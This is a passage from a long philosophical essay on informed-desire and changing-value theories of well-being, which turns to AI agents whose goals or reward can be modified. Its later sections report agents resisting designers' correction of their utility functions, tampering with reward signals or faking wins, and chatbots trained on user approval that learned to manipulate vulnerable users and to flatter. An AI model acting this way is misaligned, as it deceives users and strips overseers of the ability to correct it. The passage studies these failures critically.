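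The second premise is the easiest to doubt. People often compare lives they haven't led, and nobody needs to spend ten years in prison to rank it below ten years of nursing. The argument allows for such comparisons, but it makes comparison difficult when both lives are attractive and each changes what the person can appreciate, as in the nurse's case. A theory of well-being could leave some of these pairs unranked, but a utility function has to assign a number to every life.

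Rosati also questioned the adviser's authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, reports her claim that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. If the nurse learned that a far more experienced version of herself wanted her to join a monastery, she might reply that this person was no longer really her. Rosati thought the adviser didn't have to be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser's point of view addressed the concerns that made the nurse seek advice. That condition could exclude some informed selves, but several might still meet it and disagree with each other.

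### Informed selves who disagree

Sobel's argument about disagreement starts from the fact that a person's outlook changes over time. Informing the nurse at 25 and informing her at 33 may therefore produce two selves who give different advice. Picking one looks arbitrary, and we can't assume that they would agree. If neither has more authority, and no rule for combining their advice is better than the others, the theory gives no single answer.

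Averaging the two informed selves' utilities requires a common scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't provide. Suppose one self gives management 1 and bedside nursing 0, and the other gives management 0 and bedside nursing 1, so the totals are equal. Doubling the second self's numbers doesn't change her preferences, but bedside nursing now wins by 2 to 1.

We might let the selves vote, which avoids comparing their scales. crazy88 and their co-author suggest a parliament, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which simulated versions of a person vote and trade with each other.

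But the woman choosing between cities could have three informed selves, one for each of the three rankings that would repair her circular preferences. Each self would be consistent, yet their majority votes would bring back the circle that information was supposed to remove. If each self gives two points to her first choice and one to her second, every city gets three points. Other rules could break the tie, but someone has to choose the rule and which selves get a vote. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, a random selection would consist mostly of mad selves. A decent rule may be good enough for a machine that needs a sensible decision, but that doesn't show that the rule has found the person's own ranking.

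### The same facts in a different order

Informed selves can disagree even if they all start from the same person on the same day. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argued that the effect of a fact on someone's desires depends on how she represents it, and that no way of representing it is uniquely correct. The nurse could read in a table that good rosters halve the number of serious falls, or she could learn it from a film of one old man falling or a conversation with his daughter. All three can be accurate, but they may move her by different amounts. If the facts don't make one presentation the right one, the question of what she would want if she knew them may have several answers. Loeb raised related worries.

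Showing her every presentation doesn't solve the problem, because she has to see them in some order. Suppose she gives a weight of w to running a ward well and 1 − w to looking after patients herself, and prefers management whenever w is above 0.5. She starts at 0.5. In one experience, she fills in for the manager and rescues an exhausted team with her rosters, which moves w halfway to 1. In the other, she cares for a dying patient, which halves w.

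| Order | After one experience | After both | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosters, then patient | 0.75 | 0.375 | Bedside nursing |
| Patient, then rosters | 0.25 | 0.625 | Management |

She has had the same two experiences in both cases, but her ranking is reversed. If she keeps repeating the pair in the same order, her weight at the end of each round approaches 1/3 when the patient comes last and 2/3 when the rosters come last. Repetition removes the influence of her starting point but not the influence of the order, so Brandt's repeated picturing of the facts wouldn't settle this case.

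Beliefs don't have to work this way. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a job does or doesn't involve night shifts. One clue triples the odds and another divides them by three, so she ends at even odds whichever she hears first. If the order affected her conclusion, we could say she had reasoned badly, because the rules of probability determine what it should be. No similar rule determines how much a month with a dying patient should change what she cares about.

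The numbers in the table are invented, and perhaps experiences seldom affect people's deepest concerns like this. But an order effect requires only two experiences whose influence depends on what the person already values. A defender of a single informed ranking has to show that such effects fade as people learn more, or explain which order is correct.

### Why improve the person at all?

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), directed a more basic objection at subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she has the right kind of desire for them. He asked why the right kind should be the informed kind:

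1. Improving a procedure makes sense when the procedure tracks a truth that doesn't depend on it.
2. Subjectivists think that informed desires make things good for a person, and don't track a good that was already there.
3. So subjectivists can't justify informing her on the ground that it makes her desires more accurate about her good.
4. If they have no other justification, the improvement is ad hoc.

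Enoch compares desires to a watch. People replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch would be right whatever the state of its battery. He grants, for the sake of argument, that informed desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones, but thinks a theory needs support beyond that. He exempts philosophers who openly set out to revise the ordinary concept of value, and Sobel notes that Brandt, Railton and Lewis all wrote in that spirit.

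Sobel replies that subjectivists have another justification. There are independent facts about what an option would be like, even if there are not yet any facts about whether it is good for a person. When someone wants a job she has misunderstood, her desire is for the job as she falsely imagines it, and a desire based on an accurate picture is more truly a desire for the job. He compares this to finding out which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate and change the order of the flavours so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one, and they can do this without any view about which flavour should win.

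This is a good answer to Enoch, but it helps less with disagreement. Toothpaste distorts the taste of ice cream, so the testers know what to remove. When a month with a dying patient changes how the nurse feels about management, it isn't clear whether the experience has distorted her view of the job or shown her what she would be giving up. Sobel also says an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast of the options, and he argued in 1994 that no single self could have an accurate forecast of them all. He doesn't claim to have answered that argument, though he still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible accounts of well-being.

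### Who chooses the procedure?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds these theories attractive but has argued that they face a problem in deciding which improvements count. He imagines a robot called Clippy whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into one place in its design. They could give it more knowledge and intelligence, then check that its goal was unchanged. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place to check. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and idealization is meant to turn these into something that can serve the same role as Clippy's goal. On this theory, a person's values are whatever the right procedure produces, so we can't choose the procedure by requiring it to leave her values unchanged.

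A blow to the head is obviously not the right procedure, but other cases are harder. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Before reading it, the nurse might call it brainwashing, but afterward she would say that it had opened her eyes. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide whether her informed self should read it.

We could look for a procedure that is right regardless of her attitudes. Full information seems the best candidate, since it would leave her nothing to learn from the world. But Carlsmith thinks a fully informed self would be more like a god than a well-travelled nurse, with a brain perhaps the size of a galaxy. It might tell her to give up a world of happy puppies for one of flickering machinery, and be unable to explain the appeal in terms she understood. She couldn't tell whether it had discovered something precious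 or gone badly wrong.

Full information also might not settle her conflicts. If the facts she knows now don't determine how to weigh two things she wants for their own sake, more facts may not either. We could also require the informed self to be calm, empathetic or free of bias. But then we would be deciding that a calm judgement is better than a passionate one, and facts about the world don't establish that.

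If the right procedure for reflection is the one she trusts now, we avoid imposing anyone else's standards on her. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about which job to take. Even if she isn't, it is unclear why her opinions about reflection should overrule her other desires. Watson raised much the same question about higher-order desires. This view also implies that she can't be wrong about the procedure. Some people would choose one that fixed their opinions early and kept them permanently ignorant, and most of us would want to say that they had chosen badly.

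Arguing that they wouldn't choose that procedure if they knew more is circular, because it appeals to their idealized attitudes. To find out which procedure the informed nurse would choose, we first have to inform her, and that takes a procedure. We could accept any procedure that the resulting person would approve of, but a successful brainwashing would pass this test too. Someone whom it had turned into a paperclip maximizer would approve of it because it led to more paperclips. As with fixed points of reflection, the resulting person can endorse their new values even if those values have no claim on the person who started out.

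Carlsmith also tried adding checks. Ten copies of him might think for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step. But he could always ask why they shouldn't use a hundred copies, or take a billion years, or have someone check the checkers. In practice, people stop when more checking isn't worth the effort. That is a sensible reason to stop looking for an answer that already exists, but it doesn't work if the process is meant to define the answer, because stopping at a different point could then make a different answer true.

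### If the procedures happen to agree

The choice of procedure would matter little if every reasonable procedure gave the same answer. Carlsmith treats that as possible, and whether it is true is partly an empirical question. Researchers could give people the same arguments and experiences in different orders and see whether their values moved closer together. If they did, that would support the idea of a single informed ranking, though it wouldn't show what a self with vastly more knowledge would value.

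A committed altruist who bets on convergence could lose something she cares about now, because if the procedures disagree, an arbitrary one might turn her into an egoist. The bet is safe at most for someone with no firm values yet, for whom it may be true that no outcome is better than another if the procedures disagree.

Agreement might also have the wrong cause. Carlsmith describes a machine that produces such intense bliss that people who use it come to regard time inside it as the highest good. If all of the nurse's informed selves had tried it, they might agree completely, but their agreement wouldn't show whether they had discovered how good bliss is or had become addicted.

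If the informed selves disagree, we could favour the one most like the actual person. This fits the idea that her good should not be alien to her. But we would have to decide how to measure likeness, and the selves might tie on that measure. In the order example, she started at 0.5 and ended at either 0.375 or 0.625, so both informed selves are equally far from where she began.

A more modest approach is to count only what all the better-informed selves agree on. Suppose we score three jobs out of 10, first for running a ward well and then for looking after patients. Management scores 10 and 2, bedside nursing 2 and 10, and an insurance office 3 and 3. If one self gives running a ward a weight of 0.375 and looking after patients 0.625, the jobs are worth 5, 7 and 3. If another self swaps the weights, they are worth 7, 5 and 3. Both selves put the insurance office last, so taking that job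 would be a mistake in a clear sense, even though they disagree about the other two. Yudkowsky's proposal relies on the same kind of agreement between people. Arbital gives the example that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to become paperclips, however much they disagreed about other things.

This gives a partial ranking, and how much it covers depends on which selves are included. If the nurse had read a persuasive book in praise of quiet offices, one of her informed selves might put insurance first, and then the three jobs would have no agreed order. We could exclude that self because the book misled her, but we would need a way to distinguish misleading books from enlightening ones, which was the original problem. Requiring only a large majority would stop one odd self from vetoing everything, but we would still need to decide which selves to count.

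### Advice she could accept

Railton's version might narrow the answers, because the informed self is advising someone who knows less. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) examines what that advice could reasonably be. It makes no sense for the adviser simply to hope that a new desire will appear in the nurse's mind with no connection to her past. If the adviser instead imagines that the nurse knows everything, the two no longer differ, and she has no need for an adviser.

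Shemmer concludes that only one reading of Railton is coherent and gives definite answers. On this reading, the adviser may want something for the nurse only if it would be rational for her to accept the advice. The adviser must be able to justify the advice to her, or at least to someone she could reasonably trust, using her existing goals (or goals she already has reason to adopt) and evidence that people could in principle check. For example, the adviser can tell her that managers spend most of the week on rosters, because she wants time with patients and anyone can check this, but can't just say, "I tried both jobs and came to prefer this one."

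That would remove the order effect. The two informed selves in the table differ only because of how two experiences changed them, so neither could justify her weight to the woman who started at 0.5. Shemmer suggests in a footnote that this reading also avoids Sobel and Rosati's objection about comparing lives, but doesn't argue for it there.

Shemmer doesn't present this as a victory for Railton, because the surviving theory conflicts with common judgements about what is good for people. Suppose a man wants to see an action film and sees a good one, but watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a miserable time. Most people would say a drama would have been better for him. But nothing his adviser could have told him beforehand would have given him a reason to change his plan, since the film was just the kind he wanted. In a more serious example, a man who hates gay people would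 be happier without his prejudice, as his informed self has discovered. He has no reason he could recognize to trust that discovery, so the theory can't count losing the prejudice as good for him.

A further difficulty arises if the goals the adviser starts from conflict. The woman with circular preferences about cities could accept a well-justified argument for giving up any one of her three preferences. Shemmer's restriction prevents experiences from adding new answers, but it doesn't give her a single answer if her existing goals don't determine one.

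### Letting the actual self choose

In another proposal, the actual person makes the final decision, like someone choosing a trustee. She surveys her informed selves, chooses one to entrust with her life, and then has reason to do what that self would want her to. Defenders admit that it seems odd to leave the final decision to the ignorant person we were trying to improve. They answer that information and consistency have already removed the options based on mistakes, so she is choosing only between equally ideal selves.

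This resembles how people sometimes make large decisions. Someone may turn down a powerful job because she doesn't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it. The choice also needn't be cautious. An environmentalist might survey her possible selves, expecting to choose the climate scientist, and feel a rush of admiration for the saboteur. Subjectivists who accept the proposal must accept that result too, provided the saboteur is as well informed and consistent as the others.

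The proposal yields one answer only if there is a fact about which self she would choose. Defenders accept this, but it brings back the earlier difficulty. The nurse would have to meet her informed selves in some order, and her choice could depend on whom she met last. If so, imagining the choice doesn't reveal what she would want. If she actually makes the choice, she can create a new commitment, and her informed selves will then be versions of a woman who has made it. That may give her a reason to keep to one path, but it doesn't show that her values favored that path before she chose.

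Carlsmith goes further and thinks a person could reject her informed selves even if they all agreed. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to refuse that self's authority and try to become someone else. What the friend would want under other conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Someone who believes in a true utility function could say that refusing would be a mistake. But if refusing violated only the idealized self's verdict, calling it a mistake would assume the authority the friend was questioning.

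## What is the target if people can change their own values?

A person can dismiss her idealized self as a stranger because that self never has to exist, but she can't dismiss her later self that way. The nurse at 33 has to work the shifts she chose at 25, and she may want different things from them. If people's values change over their lives, a person may have a different utility function in each period, with no obvious reason to call any of them the true one.

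### Learning, drifting and being changed

When someone's answers change between 25 and 33, at least four things could have happened. She may have learned about values she already had, as the nurse did if she always cared most about patients and only noticed once she had left them. Her values may have drifted without anyone intending it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band, then lost all interest in music and committed herself to particle physics. Someone else may have changed her values, perhaps through advertising or threats. Or she may have changed them on purpose. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less, so he is thinking of spending more time with a friend whose attitudes he expects to pick up.

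Only learning leaves the target unchanged. In the other three cases, her answers at 25 may have been correct when she gave them. But all four can produce the same change in what she says, and more than one can happen at once. For example, Pettigrew's Aneri is choosing between the police and a conservation job, knowing that police work would probably make her value conformity more. If she joined the police, she would be choosing the job on purpose, with the change in her values as a side effect.

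Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman who tries to guard against a change in his own values. He will inherit land in several years and wants to give it to the peasants, but he expects his socialist ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He then makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as someone else. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

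Normally, the person who received a promise can release you from it, so the wife has to decide whether this is the man she promised. The problem is whose wishes have authority, and more information may not solve it, since both men may understand the land and the peasants equally well. In Pettigrew's milder case, Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his future pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

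Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want, without noticing, to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Similarly, a woman whose family would never let her go to university may sincerely say that she doesn't want to. Her preference is stable and easy to satisfy, but her lack of options produced it.

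Elster suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose someone moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer the city. If she prefers the country again as soon as she moves back, she was probably adapting to her surroundings each time. If she still prefers the city, she may have learned something. The test is useful but not conclusive, because an addiction can also persist after a move.

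L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about, such as having a first child or becoming a vampire. Someone who has never been a vampire can't foresee how good it would be for her. Asking contented vampires wouldn't help her much, because becoming vampires also changed the standards they judge by. Paul suggests that she could base her choice instead on whether she wants to find out who she would become.

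This also makes it harder to judge whether other people have influenced someone fairly. A nudge presents options in a way that steers people without removing any choices, and one test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it. In a paper on nudging, Pettigrew discusses a worry that Cass Sunstein and Paul raised about this test. If a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, she may approve afterwards only because the nudge changed her values.

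### Music or chess

Suppose a woman loves music, and a clinic offers her a treatment that would make her love chess instead. We can score both lives by her present values and by the values the treatment would give her:

| | Present values | Values after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A life of music | 10 | 2 |
| A life of chess | 3 | 12 |

She will approve of her life whether she refuses the treatment and plays music or accepts it and plays chess. The two columns have separate scales, so until we relate them, we can't compare the 10 for music with the 12 for chess to decide which life would be better.

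Judging both lives by her present values avoids this problem. By those values, music scores 10 and chess scores 3, so she should refuse. But this standard leaves out the person who has to live with the result. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is 90. He would love the rides today but probably won't at 90, yet by his present tastes the trip is well worth the price. Erik presumably also cares now about whether he will enjoy himself at 90, as most people do, and that would count against buying the trip. But if he didn't care, this standard would give him no reason to.

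We could instead judge each life by the values she would have while living it. Music then scores 10 and chess 12, so she should take the treatment if the two scores are on the same scale. This gives the right answer for Erik, but it also rewards making people easy to please. If another treatment would make her ecstatic about watching paint dry, that life might score 50, and by this standard she should choose it over both music and chess.

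A person's later approval can also be a poor guide. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. In three months the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will probably love that particular child so much that she won't wish she had waited. Most people would still say that she should wait. Cheragh has the opposite problem, because she will regret whatever she does. If she writes her novel, her literary standards will rise and the novel won't meet them, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and know that it would have met them.

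Pettigrew proposes a compromise. He had spent years wondering whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might lead him to value time with the child above time with friends. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he explains that he decided to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, rather than as a single person. A person who chooses this way uses her present beliefs about the world and a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves.

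Which selves she has depends on what she chooses. If the musician refuses the treatment, her present and later selves both score music at 10, so the average is 10. If she accepts it, her present self scores chess at 3 and her later self scores it at 12. If the present self has a weight of w and we ignore her past, the average for chess is

3w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 9w

With equal weights, chess scores 7.5 and she should refuse. She should accept only if her present self has a weight below 2/9, or about 22%.

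The most serious difficulty is where the weights come from. If her present self chooses them, her later selves get only as much influence as her present values allow. If something else determines them, she may have to give weight to selves she finds repellent. For example, if another treatment would make her enjoy cruelty, her later enjoyment would count in favour of becoming cruel. She could refuse to give that self any weight, but she would then be relying on her present values.

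### One scale for two selves

The weighted average also requires a common scale. One option is to give each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man called Michael could then increase the utility of a lemon ice cream by imagining new horrors. Each new horror would become his worst outcome and raise the ice cream's score, although he likes it no more than before. The rule would also ignore how much more one of the musician's selves cared than the other. If music and chess were the only lives she considered, each self would give its favourite a 1, so the two lives would be equally good judged by her values at the time.

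Another option is to compare the two selves through empathy, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed for comparing different people. The musician would ask whether it is better to be her present self with a career in music or her later self with a career in chess, and would then consider gambles between such possibilities. Her answers would put both selves on one scale. But she would have to imagine her later self's point of view, which, according to Paul, she may be unable to do before the treatment.

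Aneri could also look for outcomes whose value to her hasn't changed. If two outcomes have the same utilities as before she joined the police, she can use them to line up her old and new utility scales. For example, she might say that chocolate and vanilla ice cream matter exactly as much to her as they did before. Jacob Ross suggested a method like this for comparing moral theories.

Pettigrew argues that she can't find two such outcomes this way. A complete outcome includes her career as well as her ice cream, and she now values careers differently, so the utility of every complete outcome may have changed. She can truthfully say only that having chocolate instead of vanilla makes as much difference as it used to. That fixes the size of the units on the two scales but not their zero points.

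For a committee voting on a list of options, this would be enough. Adding 10 to all of one member's scores raises every option's average by the same amount, so the winner doesn't change. But the self who loves chess exists only if the musician takes the treatment, so adding 10 to all of that self's scores raises only the average for chess. With equal weights, chess rises from 7.5 to 12.5, while music stays at 10. The musician should now accept the treatment, although neither self's preferences have changed.

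Pettigrew thinks a related method of matching intervals between selves can solve the problem. Any method needs some judgement that compares the selves, and this can't be derived from their separate preferences.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

AI researchers have asked whether a machine that could change its own utility function would do so. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if their future versions still pursue it. Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent which modifies itself only for a definite gain will not change its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that the answer depends largely on how the agent evaluates its future.

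In their model, each action does something in the world and can also set the utility function the agent will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Predicts its future behaviour from |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then |

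If the musician were a hedonistic agent and the scales matched, she would take the treatment because 12 is more than 10. She would do even better with a treatment that made her perfectly satisfied with everything. Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to change itself in this way. In their model, utility runs from 0 to 1 at each step, and each step counts for a constant fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.9, an agent that assigns utility 1 to everything gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10, the highest possible total.

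An ignorant agent would assume she would keep playing music after the treatment. She would expect a score of 10 either way, so she might accept it. She would then take up chess, which is worth only 3 by her original values. A realistic agent would predict the switch to chess and refuse the treatment.

The proof for realistic agents works one step at a time. Suppose an agent has chosen the best plan by its current utility function. Switching to a policy that would do worse in some situation it might meet would lower its expected total utility by that same function, so the switch couldn't have been part of the best plan. So the next version of the agent also acts optimally by the original function, and the same argument applies to the version after that. Everitt and colleagues show that this holds even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily, whereas Hibbard's result required a definite gain before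 any change.

The theorem assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what each modification would do to it. It also assumes that the agent's utility functions score only what happens in the world, not changes to the agent itself. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that could replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A realistic program wouldn't do this, because its later self would stop trying to win. But the theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened.

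Keeping a goal doesn't make it a good one either. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly written utility function. If the function were supposed to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent would want to modify itself to stop that learning. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) similarly notes that learning values differs from learning facts, because an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to acquire new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. At 25, the nurse might have manipulated the process by refusing to spend a week with a ward manager in case it put her off the job.

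People don't consistently behave like any of these agents. Many prospective parents expect to care more about their child than about things they now prize, and they see this as a reason to have a child. A realistic agent would see it as a reason not to have a child if the change would make the agent neglect those things. But few parents would take a pill that made them delighted with everything, whereas a hedonistic agent would.

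People also care about how their values change. Giang might welcome a lighter attitude if it came from friendship but refuse the same attitude if it came from a drug. The theorem's utility functions can't express this, because they don't depend on changes to the agent. We could include such changes, but then an agent might modify itself simply because it valued being modified, and the theorem would no longer apply. Besides, Blandine never chose to lose interest in music, so there was no decision for her earlier values to guide.

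### Pointing at values that can move

A system that serves someone else also needs a way of referring to that person's values. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski distinguishes systems by what they aim at. A standard reinforcement learner aims at its reward signal. It predicts the reward it will receive and tries to increase it, so its best plan may be to take control of whatever produces the signal. For example, if a robot gets its reward from a camera that recognises bridges, it could show the camera a video of bridge-building instead of building a bridge.

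What Demski calls an observation-utility agent avoids this by judging its plans with its present estimate of what matters. It rejects a plan to corrupt that estimate because the results would be bad by the uncorrupted estimate. This is close to how a realistic agent protects its goals. The estimate can still include uncertainty about what a person wants, so the agent can keep learning.

But somebody has to define what the agent is estimating. If it is estimating how much the person will like the result, it can improve the result by changing the person. Suppose a drug makes people want nothing but more of the drug. If the agent gives it to her, she becomes very easy to satisfy, and the agent's estimate of what she now wants is accurate. The agent has tampered with her rather than with a camera or a reward signal. Demski calls this kind of manipulation the hard problem of wireheading, after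 the idea of stimulating the brain's reward centres directly.

A stable pointer would refer to a person's values in a way that lets a system learn about them without gaining anything by changing them. We could aim the system at what she wants today, before it has influenced her. The system would then have no reason to make her easier to satisfy, but this approach has the same drawback as judging the musician by her present values. If the person later changes her mind for good reasons, the system will still pursue what she used to want.

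We could also let the system follow the nurse's later values except where it had caused the change. But an assistant that accurately described a manager's working week would also change what she said she wanted. To treat this description differently from the drug, the system would need to distinguish helping her learn about her values from giving her new ones.

Demski also discusses approval-directed agents, which choose each action by how much a person would approve of it, rather than planning to increase her approval over time. Such an agent has no plan that depends on changing her later. But it needs a trustworthy model of her judgements, and it may do worse than systems that plan ahead.

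### Eight objectives for an influential assistant

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual reinforcement learning model has a set of situations, a set of actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a cognitive state θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, and the same event can get different scores under different reward functions. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

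In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at 100. Showing him three gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that maximizes the total of his reactions as they happen will convert him.

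Most people would side with the original Bob, but the reason isn't in the numbers. Suppose Bob instead hates his first session of physiotherapy and comes to value the later ones. The model could be the same, yet the influence now seems helpful. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

Another example, which they adapt from Parfit, concerns Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An AI system could motivate him to pursue it, but once he was a poet he would dislike the life, scoring it at −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues use cases like these to test eight possible objectives:

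| Objective | What does the scoring | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at each moment | Converts Bob if there is enough time for it to pay off |
| Final reward | The values the person ends up with | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The values the person starts with | Prevents legitimate changes of mind, and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
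| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the AI system | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The values at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The values at this moment, ignoring the future | Favours clickbait that pleases now and destroys trust later |
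| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody picks as correct | Requires someone to pick, and can still push the person away from those values |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward adds scores from different selves, so it needs the common scale that Pettigrew found so hard to construct. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of values, it also leads the system to influence the person's values whenever the change would raise the average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. Suppose the musician's yearly scores are on one scale, and the treatment takes away 50 points. Chess would gain her 2 points a year, so she would make up the loss after 25 years. A shorter planning horizon would prevent this influence, but the system could then also miss harms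 that take time to appear, as with clickbait.

ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' own proposals, allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. They call this requirement unambiguous desirability (UD). Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve according to one reward function without making it worse according to another. This doesn't need a common scale, because it compares scores only within each reward function. For the musician, treatment followed by chess scores 12 against 2 for music according to her later values, but 3 against 10 according to her present ones, so the system should leave her alone. This protects her from policies that any of her possible values would rank below doing nothing, but the more ways her values could change, the harder it is for a helpful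 policy to pass.

Carroll and colleagues use invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often. Their comparisons with existing systems are also looser than their theorems. They liken training recommender systems on clicks to optimizing real-time reward, and training chatbots on people's ratings to optimizing final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. This may help explain why such chatbots flatter people. But someone who has just read one answer has probably not acquired new values, so the flattery may exploit values she already had.

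Later work has produced evidence about that kind of exploitation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which had weakened the part that kept flattery in check. Both cases show how training on approval can reward something other than helping, though neither shows a system changing what real people value.

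Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change even without a theory of how to do it. They describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. A friend in the assistant's place would probably want to know whether she had reconsidered over several months or was just having a bad day. In their model, Alice's reward functions can't score how her preferences change, so she can't tell the assistant directly which changes of mind she would want it to respect.

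## What do values refer to when the person's picture of the world is wrong?

Even if Alice never changes her mind about eating well, her assistant still has to know what her wish refers to. She wants to be healthy, which is not the same as getting a good reading on her bathroom scales or believing she is healthy. People can't directly observe most of what they care about, so they have to infer it. If their inferences rely on an idea that fits nothing in the world, it is unclear what would satisfy their wishes.

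### Caring about things and not about estimates

Reward learning treats a person's utility as a latent variable in a researcher's model. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the inputs to her utility function are also latent variables in her own world-model. Her eyes and ears detect only light and sound, from which she infers trees, cars and people with feelings. If she values a friend's happiness, she wants him to be happy, not just to look happy to her.

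Wentworth models her as choosing the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | a]

Here X stands for everything in her world-model, including what she can't see, and E is the average over the ways she thinks things might be. She has to act on her estimate of u, but her utility u depends on X itself, so she may never learn how good the outcome was. For example, someone who pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system wants the name to be there, though if the engraver left it off, she might never find out.

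We can't tell from her choices that she cares about anything beyond her own experiences. Let v be the utility she would expect after taking an action a and seeing a given result. Averaging v over the results she might see gives E[u(X) | a], the expected utility of the action. So an agent that cared only about v, and therefore only about which experiences follow which actions, would make the same choices.

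Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that the news rarely covers. None of the pictures shows it, so she ranks that world the same as a similar one without a genocide. When she does see mass graves, the pictures probably come from news reports, and she ranks those worlds low. The system may conclude that she objects to mass graves in the news, and try to please her by keeping the killings out of the news.

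It could describe its plans and ask her to rank those instead. But she can't foresee all of a plan's consequences, and some of her beliefs about them may be false. A plan might also involve something she has no concept of, just as a medieval farmer had no concept of genetic engineering.

In the genocide example, the victims are real, so her ranking was mistaken by her own values. But suppose she wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, her estimate has nothing to be right or wrong about. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in someone's world-model, and what it means for them to correspond.

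### How a value can fail to pick anything out

A latent variable can fail to give a value a definite object in at least three ways:

- Nothing in the world corresponds to it, as with ghosts or perpetual motion machines.
- Several things correspond to it. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines someone who values "heat" and counts both chilli peppers and fireplaces as hot. After learning that these are physically different, she could value both or decide that only one of them matters.
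- The person has never worked out its value, and may have no way to.

The last of these is usually harmless. Suppose her utility is a sum with one term for each person in the world, and her decision affects only one of them. She can then compare her options using only that person's term. So she can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him. He is happy or unhappy whether or not she knows it, so her ignorance is only underdetermination. But he may be content only because he has learned to want very little. If her idea of happiness doesn't settle whether that counts as happiness, her value is indeterminate in his case.

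### A widow who doubts that there are souls

Suppose a widow has £1,000 to spend on masses for her late husband's soul or on help for his sister, who is ill. If people have souls, she values the masses at 10 and the help at 4. If they don't, the masses are worth 0. She begins to doubt that souls exist, and gives their existence probability p.

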